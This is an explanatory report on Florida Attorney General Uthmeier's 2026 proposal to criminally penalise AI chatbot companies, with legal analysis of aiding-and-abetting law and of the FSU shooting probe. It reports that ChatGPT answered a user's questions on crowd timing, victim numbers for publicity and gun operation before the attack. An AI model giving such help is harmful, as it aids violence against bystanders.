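# Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's September 2026 proposal for criminal penalties on AI chatbot companies

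## What Uthmeier proposed and where the proposal stands

On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that he would ask state lawmakers to make companies criminally liable when their AI chatbots take part in crimes. He spoke at a press conference in Tampa with Mark Glass, the head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, according to The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Attorney General’s Press Conference on Proposed Legislation of Criminal Sanctions* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* quotes him as wanting "criminal sanctions for these companies when their chatbots break the law". His office was already conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It was also suing the company.

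Florida's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue companies on the state's behalf, subpoena documents, and, through the Office of Statewide Prosecution, prosecute certain crimes that cross local boundaries. That branch opened the OpenAI investigation in April 2026, according to the press release in Alachua Chronicle's *Attorney General James Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Locally elected state attorneys bring most other criminal cases. No prosecutor can create a crime, which takes a bill that the state House and Senate pass and the governor signs or allows to become law. The US Constitution forbids states to punish conduct that was not a crime when it took place, so a crime the Legislature creates in 2027 could not apply to a company's part in the killings that Uthmeier cited in Tampa.

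A criminal statute usually names both an act and a mental state, or mens rea, which is what the defendant must have intended, known or disregarded. American lawyers commonly rank mental states on a scale from the Model Penal Code, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Much depends on which mental state a statute names. Suppose a man in Tampa tells a chatbot that he wants to burgle a house. The chatbot tells him when the street is emptiest and how to force a patio door, and he commits the burglary.

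If the statute required intent, prosecutors would have to prove that the company wanted the burglary to happen, which is close to impossible. Under a knowledge standard, they would have to prove that the company was aware its chatbot was helping a burglar, which they might do by showing that an employee had read the conversation and let it continue. Recklessness is easier to prove. The company must have known of a serious and unjustified risk that its chatbot would help burglars and released it anyway, so the evidence would probably be internal test results. Under a negligence standard, prosecutors would only have to prove that a reasonably careful company would have seen the risk, even if this company did not. Strict liability requires no proof of any mental state, so prosecutors could convict the company by proving that the chatbot gave the answer and the burglary took place, however carefully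 the company had tested its product.

Uthmeier's office has not said which of these it wants. The Capitolist reported on the day of the proposal, in *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), that the office had not released full legislative language or specified how much knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would need to show.

There may not have been any bill text to release. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reported that nobody had yet drafted the legislation. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported that the work was in its early stages and that the office was still settling details with lawmakers. The reports could both be accurate if the office had an outline or some fragments in September but no finished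 bill. The provisions below come from a press statement and a press conference, so a small difference in wording between two accounts may be a reporter's paraphrase rather than a drafter's decision. The differences still matter because whoever writes the bill will have to resolve each one.

### The provisions

Uthmeier described the companies he had in mind in two ways. According to CBS News, a company would be liable if it "owns, controls or distributes" an AI product that takes part in a crime. He also described the companies as having "practical control" over a chatbot, meaning power over its design, training, deployment or safety settings.

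It is unclear how the two descriptions fit together. The Capitolist treats companies with practical control as examples of those that own, control or distribute a system, so the phrase widens the list. CBS News wrote that the proposal "targeted" companies with practical control, so the phrase could narrow it. The Capitolist also lists design, training, deployment *or* safety settings, so power over any one would be enough, while CBS News puts *and* before the last item, which read literally would require power over all four. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* has "development" in place of "deployment". This may be a slip, but the two words cover different firms, since a business that offers somebody else's model to the public deploys it without having developed it. State AG Report also mentions making the system available to Florida users, which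 would tie the crime to the state even when the company has no office there.

It is also unclear which products the law would cover. Uthmeier mostly spoke of chatbots, but press accounts use "chatbots", "AI products" and "AI systems" interchangeably, though they mean different things. At the Tampa press conference, Glass described criminals who clone voices and write malware with AI, FOX 13 reported, and a nurse, Melissa Sims, told of her arrest in January 2025 over a text message that she says was fake. A voice-cloning tool is an AI system but would not ordinarily be called a chatbot. If the bill covers only conversational AI, much of what the speakers complained about falls outside it.

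Descriptions of what would trigger liability also vary. CBS News reported that the new penalties would apply to companies whose products "aid or abet" crimes, and also that a company would be liable if its product "participates" in one. Uthmeier spoke of chatbots that "break the law". State AG Report refers to systems "involved in a crime", and Green's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* refers to chatbots that "facilitate or commit crimes".

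To aid and abet is to help or encourage another person to commit a crime, and the law normally requires that the helper meant to help. The offender is a human, here the burglar, and the chatbot is the helper. "Break the law" instead implies that the chatbot is the offender, as when it talks a pensioner out of her savings with no human swindler directing it. But a chatbot is not a person in law and cannot commit an offence, so a statute built on that idea would have to treat the chatbot's output as an act of the company. Uthmeier came close to this in his written statement, where he reasoned that the chatbot cannot be prosecuted but "the corporation that designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription" can.

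"Participates" could cover either case. CBS News' sentence about participation mentions no mental state, so a statute in those words might impose strict liability, or might leave judges to decide which mental state to read into it. "Involved" and "facilitate" are broader still. If the burglar had asked the chatbot only for the time of the last bus home, the answer would have facilitated the burglary and the chatbot would in some sense have been involved, but few people would say it had aided and abetted the crime. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* listed as open questions how prosecutors would establish that a system had "participated" and what legal standard would apply to the company.

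Uthmeier said in Tampa that the accused Florida State University gunman's questions to ChatGPT should at the very least have raised a red flag so that police could assess the threat themselves, Perry reported. No account of the proposal describes a provision requiring companies to alert police. A ban on helping would not by itself create that duty, since a chatbot could refuse every one of the burglar's questions without its maker reporting him. The drafter would also have to decide whether failing to report him counts as participation.

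The proposed penalties are fines, restitution (payments to victims ordered as part of a criminal sentence), court-ordered monitorship and suspension. Under monitorship, an outside monitor would supervise the company and report on whether it was correcting its conduct. Suspension would temporarily stop the company from doing business in Florida. The accounts describe the fines as "hefty", "heavy" or "significant", but they give no amounts for the fines and no length for the monitorship or suspension.

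They also do not agree that suspension is on the list, or on whether a company must profit from the chatbot to be liable.

| Account | Apparent basis | Profit from the system | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Press conference | Not mentioned | Yes |
| FOX 35 Orlando | News Service of Florida | Not mentioned | Yes |
| FOX 13 | Press conference | In a spoken remark: "they significantly profit" | "In some cases", after a conviction |
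| Perry | Press conference | Not mentioned | "Possibly" |
| Green | Announcement | Not mentioned | Yes, but no payments to victims |
| The Capitolist | Written statement | Only in the remark about subscriptions | No |
| State AG Report | Written statement | Listed beside owning, controlling and distributing | No |

Whether an account includes suspension depends on what it was based on. The Capitolist quotes the same words that MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) published as the official statement, and State AG Report lists the same three penalties as The Capitolist. Reporters who covered the event itself list suspension as a fourth. Most likely, the written release named three penalties and Uthmeier added suspension when he spoke. Not all the accounts in the table are independent, though. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for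 chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) is the same story that CBS News ran, and FOX 35 Orlando credits the News Service of Florida for a story with several of the same quotations, so these probably go back to a single report. FOX 13 and Perry are better evidence of what Uthmeier said, and both show him hedging on suspension, which is the harshest of the four penalties and the most tentative.

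The proposal does not seem to require that a company profit from its chatbot to be liable. In the remark that FOX 13 quotes, Uthmeier mentioned profit to explain why companies should answer for their chatbots, not to define which ones would. Only State AG Report includes profit in the definition, and it does so inconsistently. One sentence covers a business that owns, controls *or* distributes a system, while the next covers companies that "own, control, distribute, and profit" from it. If the second wording came from the release and survived into a bill, the law would be much narrower. It would exclude a university that offered a free chatbot and a company that only distributed one.

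### One burglary and five companies

Suppose the Tampa burglar got his advice from a home-repair assistant app that a small business had built on another company's language model. Several companies would have helped produce that advice.

Every version of the announced wording clearly covers the model's developer, which owns the model, designed and trained it, makes money from it, supplies it to others, and set the safety rules that should have blocked the answer. It is still unresolved what mental state the offense would require, and so whether the developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

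The business that built the app owns and distributes the chatbot that the burglar used. It chose to offer the app in Florida and wrote the standing instructions that shape how the model behaves in the app. It did not train the model and cannot retrain it. The wording would cover this business if it is enough to own or distribute the chatbot, or to have practical control over its deployment or safety settings, but not if prosecutors must also show control over design and training. The announcement also leaves open how responsibility would divide between the two companies. The app business may have switched off a sound filter supplied by the developer, or the filter may never have worked. A law that made both companies liable in either case would be simple to apply but harsh on a company that had done its part properly.

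An app store distributes a chatbot app in the everyday sense of the word, and under CBS News' version of the list, that alone would make the store's owner liable. Yet the store did not design or train the chatbot, and can only refuse the app or remove it. A profit condition would not necessarily exempt the store, since stores commonly keep a share of what users pay. Whether the owner would be liable is unclear, and depends on whether "practical control" limits the word "distributes" or is a separate basis for liability.

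The cloud host, which rents out the computers that run the model, is probably outside most versions of the proposal. It doesn't own the chatbot, offer it to the public or choose its answers, though it could cut off the service. But many cloud companies also sell access to AI models from their own catalogues, and a host that did so here would be distributing the model much as a shop distributes goods. If a court read it broadly, State AG Report's phrase about making the system available to Florida users could cover even hosts that only rent out machines.

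In the least settled of the five cases, the facts are the same except that the app business used a model with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine and alter it, including by training away its refusals. The publisher designed, trained and distributed the model, so the "or" versions of the wording appear to cover it. But it lost practical control over deployment and safety settings when the app business downloaded the weights. If it gave the weights away, a profit condition might exclude it. It could also argue that it never distributed a chatbot, because the weights can't answer questions until someone runs the model. Whether the wording covers the publisher matters because, if the burglar had downloaded the weights and run the model on his own laptop, with no app and no host, the publisher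 would be the only company behind the advice.

### Social media, executives and the question of a ban

Uthmeier said the proposal would concentrate on what AI systems say and do but might also cover social media companies whose use of AI leads to crimes, FOX 13 reported. A social network that offers its own chatbot would already be covered as the chatbot's owner, so the extension would add something only if it reached other uses of AI, such as the software that decides which posts a user sees, which would make the law much broader. The idea is consistent with Uthmeier's complaint, also made in Tampa, that big technology companies had "got a hall pass" for fifteen years while addictive features harmed children, as Green quoted him. No account reports any wording for the extension.

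Uthmeier's remarks on executives belong more to the OpenAI investigation than to the proposal. He conceded that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" and said that his office was looking at how far corporate executives were involved in the chatbot's behaviour, according to Perry. He asked what designs they had chosen, with what intention, and how aware they had been of the crimes. These questions suggest that his prosecutors regard awareness as important to the case they are building under existing law, but the new law might not require it. All four proposed penalties fall on companies, and no account mentions a penalty for an individual executive.

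"This is not a ban on AI," Uthmeier said. He added that AI was here whether people liked it or not, and that he wanted it to give people useful tools, including tools for catching criminals. His description of the proposal is fair, since nothing in the announcement forbids companies to offer chatbots, and FOX 13 reported that suspension would come only after a conviction. For a suspended company, however, the suspension would have the effect of a ban in Florida for as long as it lasted. A company that could not tell in advance what counted as participation might also withhold some features from Florida users before any prosecution.

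### The path through the Legislature

The Florida Legislature's next regular session opens on 2 March 2027 and runs for sixty days. Uthmeier said he had spoken with several interested lawmakers, according to CBS News, which did not name them. By early December 2026, press coverage had not identified a bill carrying the proposal or a sponsor for one. A bill may still exist, since members file bills in the months before a session, often without announcing them. A special session is also coming on Amendment 3, a property-tax cut that voters have approved. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) reports that the Legislature's new leaders spoke of that session with concern in November. Lawmakers could take up Uthmeier's proposal there only if two-thirds of each chamber agreed, because Florida's constitution otherwise limits a special session to the subjects for which it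 meets.

The best guide to the proposal's chances is the fate of another 2026 AI bill, SB 482, which Senator Tom Leek sponsored after Governor Ron DeSantis asked for an "AI Bill of Rights". The bill would have let parents control their children's interactions with chatbots, given people the right to know whether they were talking to a human or a machine, restricted the unauthorised use of a person's name or likeness, and barred state agencies from contracts with AI firms tied to countries such as China. The Senate passed it by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March, as WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026) reported. The House companion bill, HB 1395, needed approval from four committees, but none of them heard it.

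The obstacle was House Speaker Daniel Perez, who controlled what the chamber took up. "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI," he told reporters on the day of the Senate vote, adding that he expected the White House to act at the right time to protect children. DeSantis tried again in April by putting AI on a special session's agenda, and Senator Jason Brodeur filed what he described as the same bill, now SB 2-D. According to the official history in the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026), he filed it on 24 April, the Senate passed it 37 to 1 on 28 April, and it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

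This time Perez also gave a procedural reason. In a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (2026), he said that no bills on the subject had been filed before the session began. Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026) reported that the session opened on 28 April. The Senate's bill had been filed four days earlier, so Perez may have meant only House bills. His objection in principle had not changed. According to the Miami Herald, he pointed to President Trump's executive order seeking to centralise AI regulation, and signalled that his successor, Sam Garrison, would take up the issue if Congress did not.

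The two Senate votes show that almost no senators opposed state regulation of AI. Erin Grall voted against both bills because she thought they did too little. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that she argued in April that the bill would persuade parents that the Legislature had protected their children when it had not. But the votes do not show that senators would support Uthmeier's proposal, which is harsher. SB 482 relied mainly on consent and disclosure rules, and its text (Florida Senate, *CS for SB 482*, 2026) classed "knowing or reckless" violations as deceptive or unfair practices, terms from consumer protection law rather than criminal law. Unlike the September announcement, the bill also specified which mental states it covered. Even so, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a national trade group, opposed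 the bill because of its compliance burden. Criminal convictions and suspension from the state would presumably draw much more opposition.

The House has had a new Speaker, Garrison, since 17 November 2026. He is to preside over the regular sessions of 2027 and 2028, according to The Capitolist's *Rep. Sam Garrison Designated as Next Florida House Speaker* (2025). *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reported that he used his first speech to urge the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, after two years in which it had deferred to Washington. He also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). The committee would be a natural first stop for an AI bill in the House, where HB 1395 never got a hearing.

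This change in the House's attitude to AI is the largest development in the proposal's favour since September, but it is not an endorsement of Uthmeier's plan. Garrison warned that AI systems might improve themselves so fast that people could no longer understand or control them. A House worried about that might prefer testing rules or licences to a law about chatbots that help burglars. The Legislature will also have competing priorities and little money to spare. Amendment 3 will cost local governments an estimated $12 billion, which Garrison called the state's biggest fiscal challenge in a generation, and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, put the cost of living first. DeSantis, the most prominent backer of state AI rules, leaves office in January, so another Republican will decide whether to sign any bill that passes.

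Rule changes before the House in November would set earlier deadlines for filing bills and let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day, Focal News reported. Earlier deadlines would leave less time to write Uthmeier's measure, which nobody had drafted in September. The same-day rule could help it, since a sponsor could add his language to another AI bill late in the session. But members would then have only hours to settle questions his office had left open for months, especially what mental state the crime would require.

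## The Florida State University shooting and Florida's law on aiding a crime

Uthmeier's case for a new crime relies heavily on a shooting that his prosecutors are already investigating under existing law. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, at the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police shot and wounded the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there. Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

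Reports differ on whether the gunman wounded five other people or six. The Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site, gave the number as five in a detailed account of the chat logs, which Orlando Weekly republished. Six is probably right, because NPR's story, which WYSU ran as *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), first gave five and was later corrected to six. The seven counts of attempted murder don't establish the number wounded, since prosecutors can bring that charge over someone the gunman missed.

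Ikner's trial will start in June 2027 instead of on 19 October 2026, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). The Legislature's regular session should be over by then, so lawmakers may vote on Uthmeier's proposal before any jury has considered ChatGPT's responses to Ikner.

### What the chat logs show

The Leon County State Attorney's Office, which is prosecuting Ikner, released his conversations with ChatGPT to reporters. The Phoenix received more than 13,000 messages, the earliest from March 2024. WYSU reported that a little over 200 AI messages had gone into evidence by April 2026. The press has quoted fewer still, naturally choosing the most alarming ones.

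Ikner used ChatGPT almost daily for help with homework, clothes, weight loss and dating. He also wrote about loneliness and suicide. In some of those conversations ChatGPT told him it could not diagnose him, suggested he speak to a counsellor and mentioned crisis hotlines, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He asked several times about the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and in March 2025 he asked about two earlier school shootings.

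Shortly after nine on the morning of the attack, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university. ChatGPT described a lockdown, national news coverage and official condolences. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually took to attract media attention, and ChatGPT gave him a rough threshold. About a minute later he asked about that many victims at Florida State, and ChatGPT said the national press would almost certainly cover it.

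Over the next two and a half hours he asked what happens to school shooters in the courts and prisons, when the student union was busiest, and how to operate two kinds of gun. ChatGPT answered in detail. In one exchange it warned him that a certain kind of ammunition would be dangerous in one of the guns, asked what he planned to use it for, and offered to recommend a gun or ammunition. At 11:54 he asked his last question, about readying his shotgun to fire. WLRN (2026) reported that the first shot came at 11:57, which was within the busy period ChatGPT had given him. WKMG puts the question about the student union last, but the Phoenix's order is more reliable because it gives clock times.

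Ikner does not tell ChatGPT in any of the published messages that he means to shoot anyone. The messages also support only part of Uthmeier's account. He said that ChatGPT advised Ikner on which gun and ammunition to use, whether the gun would work at close range, and when and where he would find the most victims, according to WUSF's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing of 2* (2026). The published extracts show advice about ammunition and timing. But Ikner himself named the student union in the question that WKMG quotes, and the extracts do not show ChatGPT choosing his guns. Investigators say one of the guns was his stepmother's former service weapon, according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (2026). Uthmeier's prosecutors have reviewed the logs and may be relying on exchanges that no reporter has quoted.

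### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, soon after the first reports on the logs, and added a criminal one on 21 April. According to the press release in Alachua Chronicle, the Office of Statewide Prosecution subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with police and reporting crimes. The subpoena covers 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting, so it should show whether OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. Prosecutors also asked for organisation charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the attack, and for OpenAI's public statements about the attack. Uthmeier also planned to subpoena all of Ikner's account information, as Caputo reported in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT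 is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (2026).

The organisation charts would show prosecutors who was responsible for the rules, and the policies might show what those people expected users to do. The published list does not mention safety tests, which would be the most direct evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT might help someone plan violence. Some tests might fall under "internal training materials". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) interprets the subpoenas as covering how OpenAI trains its language model, but "training materials" could describe staff manuals at least as well.

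On 27 April Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killings of two University of South Florida students, because the man accused of killing them had also asked ChatGPT questions. In September he promised further subpoenas. By early December 2026 press coverage had not described the contents of those subpoenas or reported criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees. The court action reported so far has been civil. Uthmeier sued the company on 1 June and made a new filing in September seeking to stop its development work, as Rohrer reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

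OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told NPR that the chatbot gave factual answers that people could find "broadly across public sources on the internet" and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She called it a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. In a statement published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Waters said that after learning of the shooting, the company identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and shared the information with police. OpenAI did not answer the Phoenix's questions about when it contacted the police or how its system for reporting users works.

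### What Florida requires of a helper

Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, a person who aids a crime is guilty of the crime itself, so someone who aids a murder is guilty of murder. The law covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence that someone then commits or attempts, according to the text in the Florida Senate's *Principal; Accessory; Attempt; Solicitation; Conspiracy* (2022). Florida calls both the helper and the person who commits the offence principals in the first degree, and they face the same charge and punishment whether or not they were at the scene.

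The section doesn't mention a mental state, so read literally, it would make the shop that sold the Tampa burglar his crowbar guilty of a crime. Florida's courts have avoided that result by requiring intent. The leading decision is the Florida Supreme Court's *Staten v. State* (1988), which held that a helper must intend that the crime be committed and do something to help the person who commits it. The Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Scott Ammons v. State of Florida* (2018) applied the same test to a charge of trafficking in methamphetamine.

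Susan Staten and four others had planned to rob a drug dealer. She waited in a car with one of them while the other three robbed him and shot him dead, and then she drove the group away. She argued that the evidence showed only that she knew of the crime by the time she drove off. The court agreed that merely knowing about a crime in progress or being at the scene, even as the driver, is not participation. But witnesses had placed her at several discussions of the plan, so the jury could infer that she had meant to take part.

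Florida judges explain this rule to juries in standard instruction 3.5(a), which the Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013) quotes in full. If another person committed or attempted the crime, the helper is a principal when:

- the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done";
- the helper did some act or said some word;
- the helper intended that act or word to incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise the other person to commit the crime; and
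- the act or word had that effect.

Advice alone can therefore be enough, but the helper must both want the crime to happen and mean the particular words to contribute to it. Hayes, who was appealing a conviction for home invasion robbery, objected that the instruction tells jurors they "must" treat such a person as having done everything the perpetrator did, while the statute says only that a principal "may be charged, convicted, and punished". The court answered that the statute defines who is a principal, and that "may" describes only the consequences.

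Helping someone commit a crime is not enough for guilt without intent, as the Florida District Court of Appeal's decision in *S.G. v. State* (1991) shows. A boy, S.G., struck a schoolmate in the face, others joined in the beating, and one of them took the victim's jewellery while he was on the ground. The first punch made the theft easier, but the court reversed the finding that S.G. had committed armed robbery because nothing he did showed that he intended to rob anyone.

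Misti Ehrlich, by contrast, was not at the scene of the shooting for which she was convicted of second-degree murder. According to the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *Ehrlich v. State* (1999), which upheld her convictions, she enlisted two men to stop a witness from testifying against her boyfriend. She offered them the boyfriend's gun, told them to buy new ammunition and took them to steal a car. She then waited on a friend's porch nearby while they shot up the witness's house, killing two people. Some of her help, like some of ChatGPT's, was advice about weapons, but she had her own reason for wanting the witness silenced.

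Florida courts also let prosecutors prove a helper's intent by showing that he knew the perpetrator intended the crime, even without proof that he wanted it himself. The Florida Supreme Court cited this rule in Staten's case, although it is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that mere knowledge is not participation, or with the words "conscious intent" in the jury instruction. The rule probably means that a jury may infer intent when someone knows that another person is about to commit murder and deliberately helps him anyway. Someone who knows and does nothing would still not be a principal. The rule matters for OpenAI because an employee could in principle have known that a user was planning a shooting, even though it is hard to imagine anyone at the company wanting one.

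### Applying the test to ChatGPT's answers

Prosecutors would have little trouble showing that ChatGPT supplied the kind of words the jury instruction covers. Their best evidence is the final exchange, three minutes before the first shot, in which ChatGPT explained how to operate a gun. The instruction also requires proof that the words actually helped, but not that the attack would have failed without them. Ikner probably needed to know how his gun worked, since he asked minutes before the attack. He may have known some of the other answers already, and any student could have guessed when the union was busy.

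OpenAI's argument that the information was public does little to rebut this. Someone who hands a burglar a crowbar has helped him, even though hardware shops sell them. The argument is stronger on intent, because a general-purpose tool routinely gives out ordinary facts, and doing so doesn't imply a wish to help a killer.

The company also argues that ChatGPT did not encourage the attack, which is consistent with the published extracts, as they contain no urging. The Tallahassee television station WCTV also described the answers as apparently factual, in a story that WBBJ ran as *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. But a principal need not have encouraged the crime, since assistance or advice would be enough. The offer to recommend a gun or ammunition also went beyond answering a question, although it reads like something a shop assistant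 might say to any customer and is consistent with ignorance of any plan.

Failing to warn the police would not make OpenAI a principal, because the jury instruction requires the defendant to have done or said something. Yet much of the April subpoena concerns the company's reporting policies, and Uthmeier complained in Tampa that the conversation should have raised a red flag. Under section 777.011, those records would be useful mainly as evidence of what employees knew.

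### Would a person have faced a murder charge?

Uthmeier has said repeatedly that if ChatGPT were a person, his office would charge it with murder. Law360 quotes a more exact version, in which the person would be charged as a principal in first-degree murder.

Whether this is right depends on how much the imagined person knew. Suppose Ikner had sent his questions to a gun shop's helpline and a different employee had answered each one. The employee who took the last question would have known only that a customer did not understand how his gun worked, and no jury could properly convict the employee on that basis.

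If Ikner had sent all of these messages to one friend who knew about guns, the friend would have read questions in a single morning about how people would react to a shooting at the university, how much publicity a certain number of victims there would bring, when the union was busiest and how to operate two weapons. By 11:54 the friend would have had strong reason to suspect an attack. If he answered anyway, prosecutors could reasonably charge him, and a jury might find that he knew what Ikner intended.

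The friend could still argue in his defence that Ikner never announced a plan and had been asking about massacres and bombings for a year without hurting anyone. Suspecting an attack is not the same as knowing about it, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction would be likely only if the friend had wanted the attack or Ikner had told him about it plainly. Uthmeier's claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about charges, which need much less proof than a conviction, but it overstates how strong the case would be at trial.

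The comparison also assumes what prosecutors would have to prove, because a person in ChatGPT's place would have understood at least some of the conversation and so could have known or intended something. ChatGPT answered the first question that morning in about two seconds, according to the Phoenix, and nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI saw the conversation before the shooting. Uthmeier has conceded that ChatGPT is not a person, but added that there is "nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct", Caputo reported. Companies can commit crimes, but they do so through people, so prosecutors would still have to find somebody at OpenAI with the necessary intent.

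### Whose intent could count

The chatbot's own state of mind is the least promising basis for proving intent. A Daily Journal legal commentary, *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, argues that a chatbot cannot form a morally blameworthy desire, and so cannot be an accomplice however useful its answers were. A prosecutor might reply that a system able to connect Ikner's questions had, in some practical sense, the information it needed to recognise the danger, but that would not satisfy the jury instruction, which is about the defendant's conscious intent. The defendant would be OpenAI, so a court would have to treat a program's processing as a company's intention, which is a large step without a statute.

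An employee who had read Ikner's messages would be a much better candidate. OpenAI has faced a case closer to this. A user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT allegedly carried out an attack that killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, months after the company banned the account. The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's systems had flagged the posts and that staff had considered alerting the police, according to WYSU. A similar flag in Ikner's subpoenaed account records would change the investigation considerably, but prosecutors would still have to prove that an employee understood his plan and deliberately let ChatGPT go on helping him. They would then have to show that the employee's knowledge counted as the company's under the rules of corporate criminal liability.

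Uthmeier seems more interested in the people who designed ChatGPT and decided to sell it. In April he said that his office would examine who "knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He added that people should be held accountable if they knew that such events "might take place" and carried on for profit. Carrying on despite a known risk suggests recklessness, and "should have done" suggests negligence, but section 777.011 requires an intention that the murder take place. Knowing that a few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would misuse it does not mean that a manager intended, or even knew of, an attack in Tallahassee.

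Some legal commentary on the case overlooks this difference. In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) write that the key question is whether the developer meant its AI to help wrongdoers, knew that people would probably use it for crime, or deliberately disregarded obvious dangers. A criminal investigation could reasonably look for any of these, but only intent plainly satisfies Florida's test for a principal.

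Ramsden and Loring, lawyers at Jones Walker, compare the records that prosecutors want with the evidence in a New Mexico civil case against Meta. The jury in that case heard that Meta had received repeated warnings about specific harms to children and had kept the design choices that contributed to them. Similar records from OpenAI would badly damage the company, but they would show that it had tolerated a risk, not that it had intended anyone to die.

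Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness, the rule that a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. A Just Security guide to criminal liability and generative AI describes this as one way to prove a mental state, but notes that aiding and abetting typically requires specific intent. The argument might work if somebody at OpenAI had chosen not to open flagged conversations to avoid knowing about planned attacks. It would be much weaker if nobody read Ikner's messages because the company had too many users or wanted to protect their privacy.

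Lawyers who have commented publicly mostly expect the state to struggle, though not all think the attempt is misguided. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said Uthmeier faced a tough road, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). He also asked how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, called the case incredibly important for highlighting the dangers of such systems, however it turns out. Ramsden and Loring are more open to the state's theory, arguing that automation does not necessarily protect a company if the people who set its designs and policies had the relevant knowledge.

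Legal experts consulted by the news agency AFP thought negligence or recklessness would be the most plausible basis for charges (*Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, The Star, 2026). AFP noted that such offences are often misdemeanours, so a conviction might bring only a light sentence. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. Without them, he thought, liability was possible in theory but difficult in practice. Brandon Garrett of Duke University stressed the higher burden of proof in criminal cases and said regulation would be "a much more sensible system".

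Volokh's worry about surveillance applies more to Uthmeier's proposal than to current law. Liability under section 777.011 depends on intent or knowledge, so a company that reads few conversations faces less risk than one that reads many. A law based on recklessness would push companies to read more, since ignoring an obvious danger could itself be criminal. It would also cover the kind of conduct that the investigation seems most likely to find evidence of. But a statute that only punished companies whose chatbots "aid or abet" crimes might change very little, because courts could read intent into it. They already do this with section 777.011, whose text also specifies no mental state.

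### The South Florida killings and help after a crime

In the second case in the investigation, some of the suspect's questions came after the victims had disappeared, which raises an issue that the first case did not. Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, doctoral students from Bangladesh at the University of South Florida in Tampa, went missing on 16 April 2026. Prosecutors accuse Limon's roommate, Hisham Abugharbieh, of stabbing them to death and disposing of their bodies in trash bags. A grand jury indicted him on 7 May, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office's *State Attorney's Office Seeking Death Penalty for Man Accused of Murdering Two* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, as The American Bazaar's *Roommate suspected in killing of two Bangladeshi USF students arraigned* (2026) reported.

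Prosecutors say that in the days before the students vanished, Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, changing a car's identification number and keeping a gun at home. Court TV's *Suspect in USF students' deaths asked Chat GPT for advice* reports that on 19 April he asked about gunshots and whether Apple would know who was using a second-hand phone. On 23 April he asked what a police term for a missing person meant.

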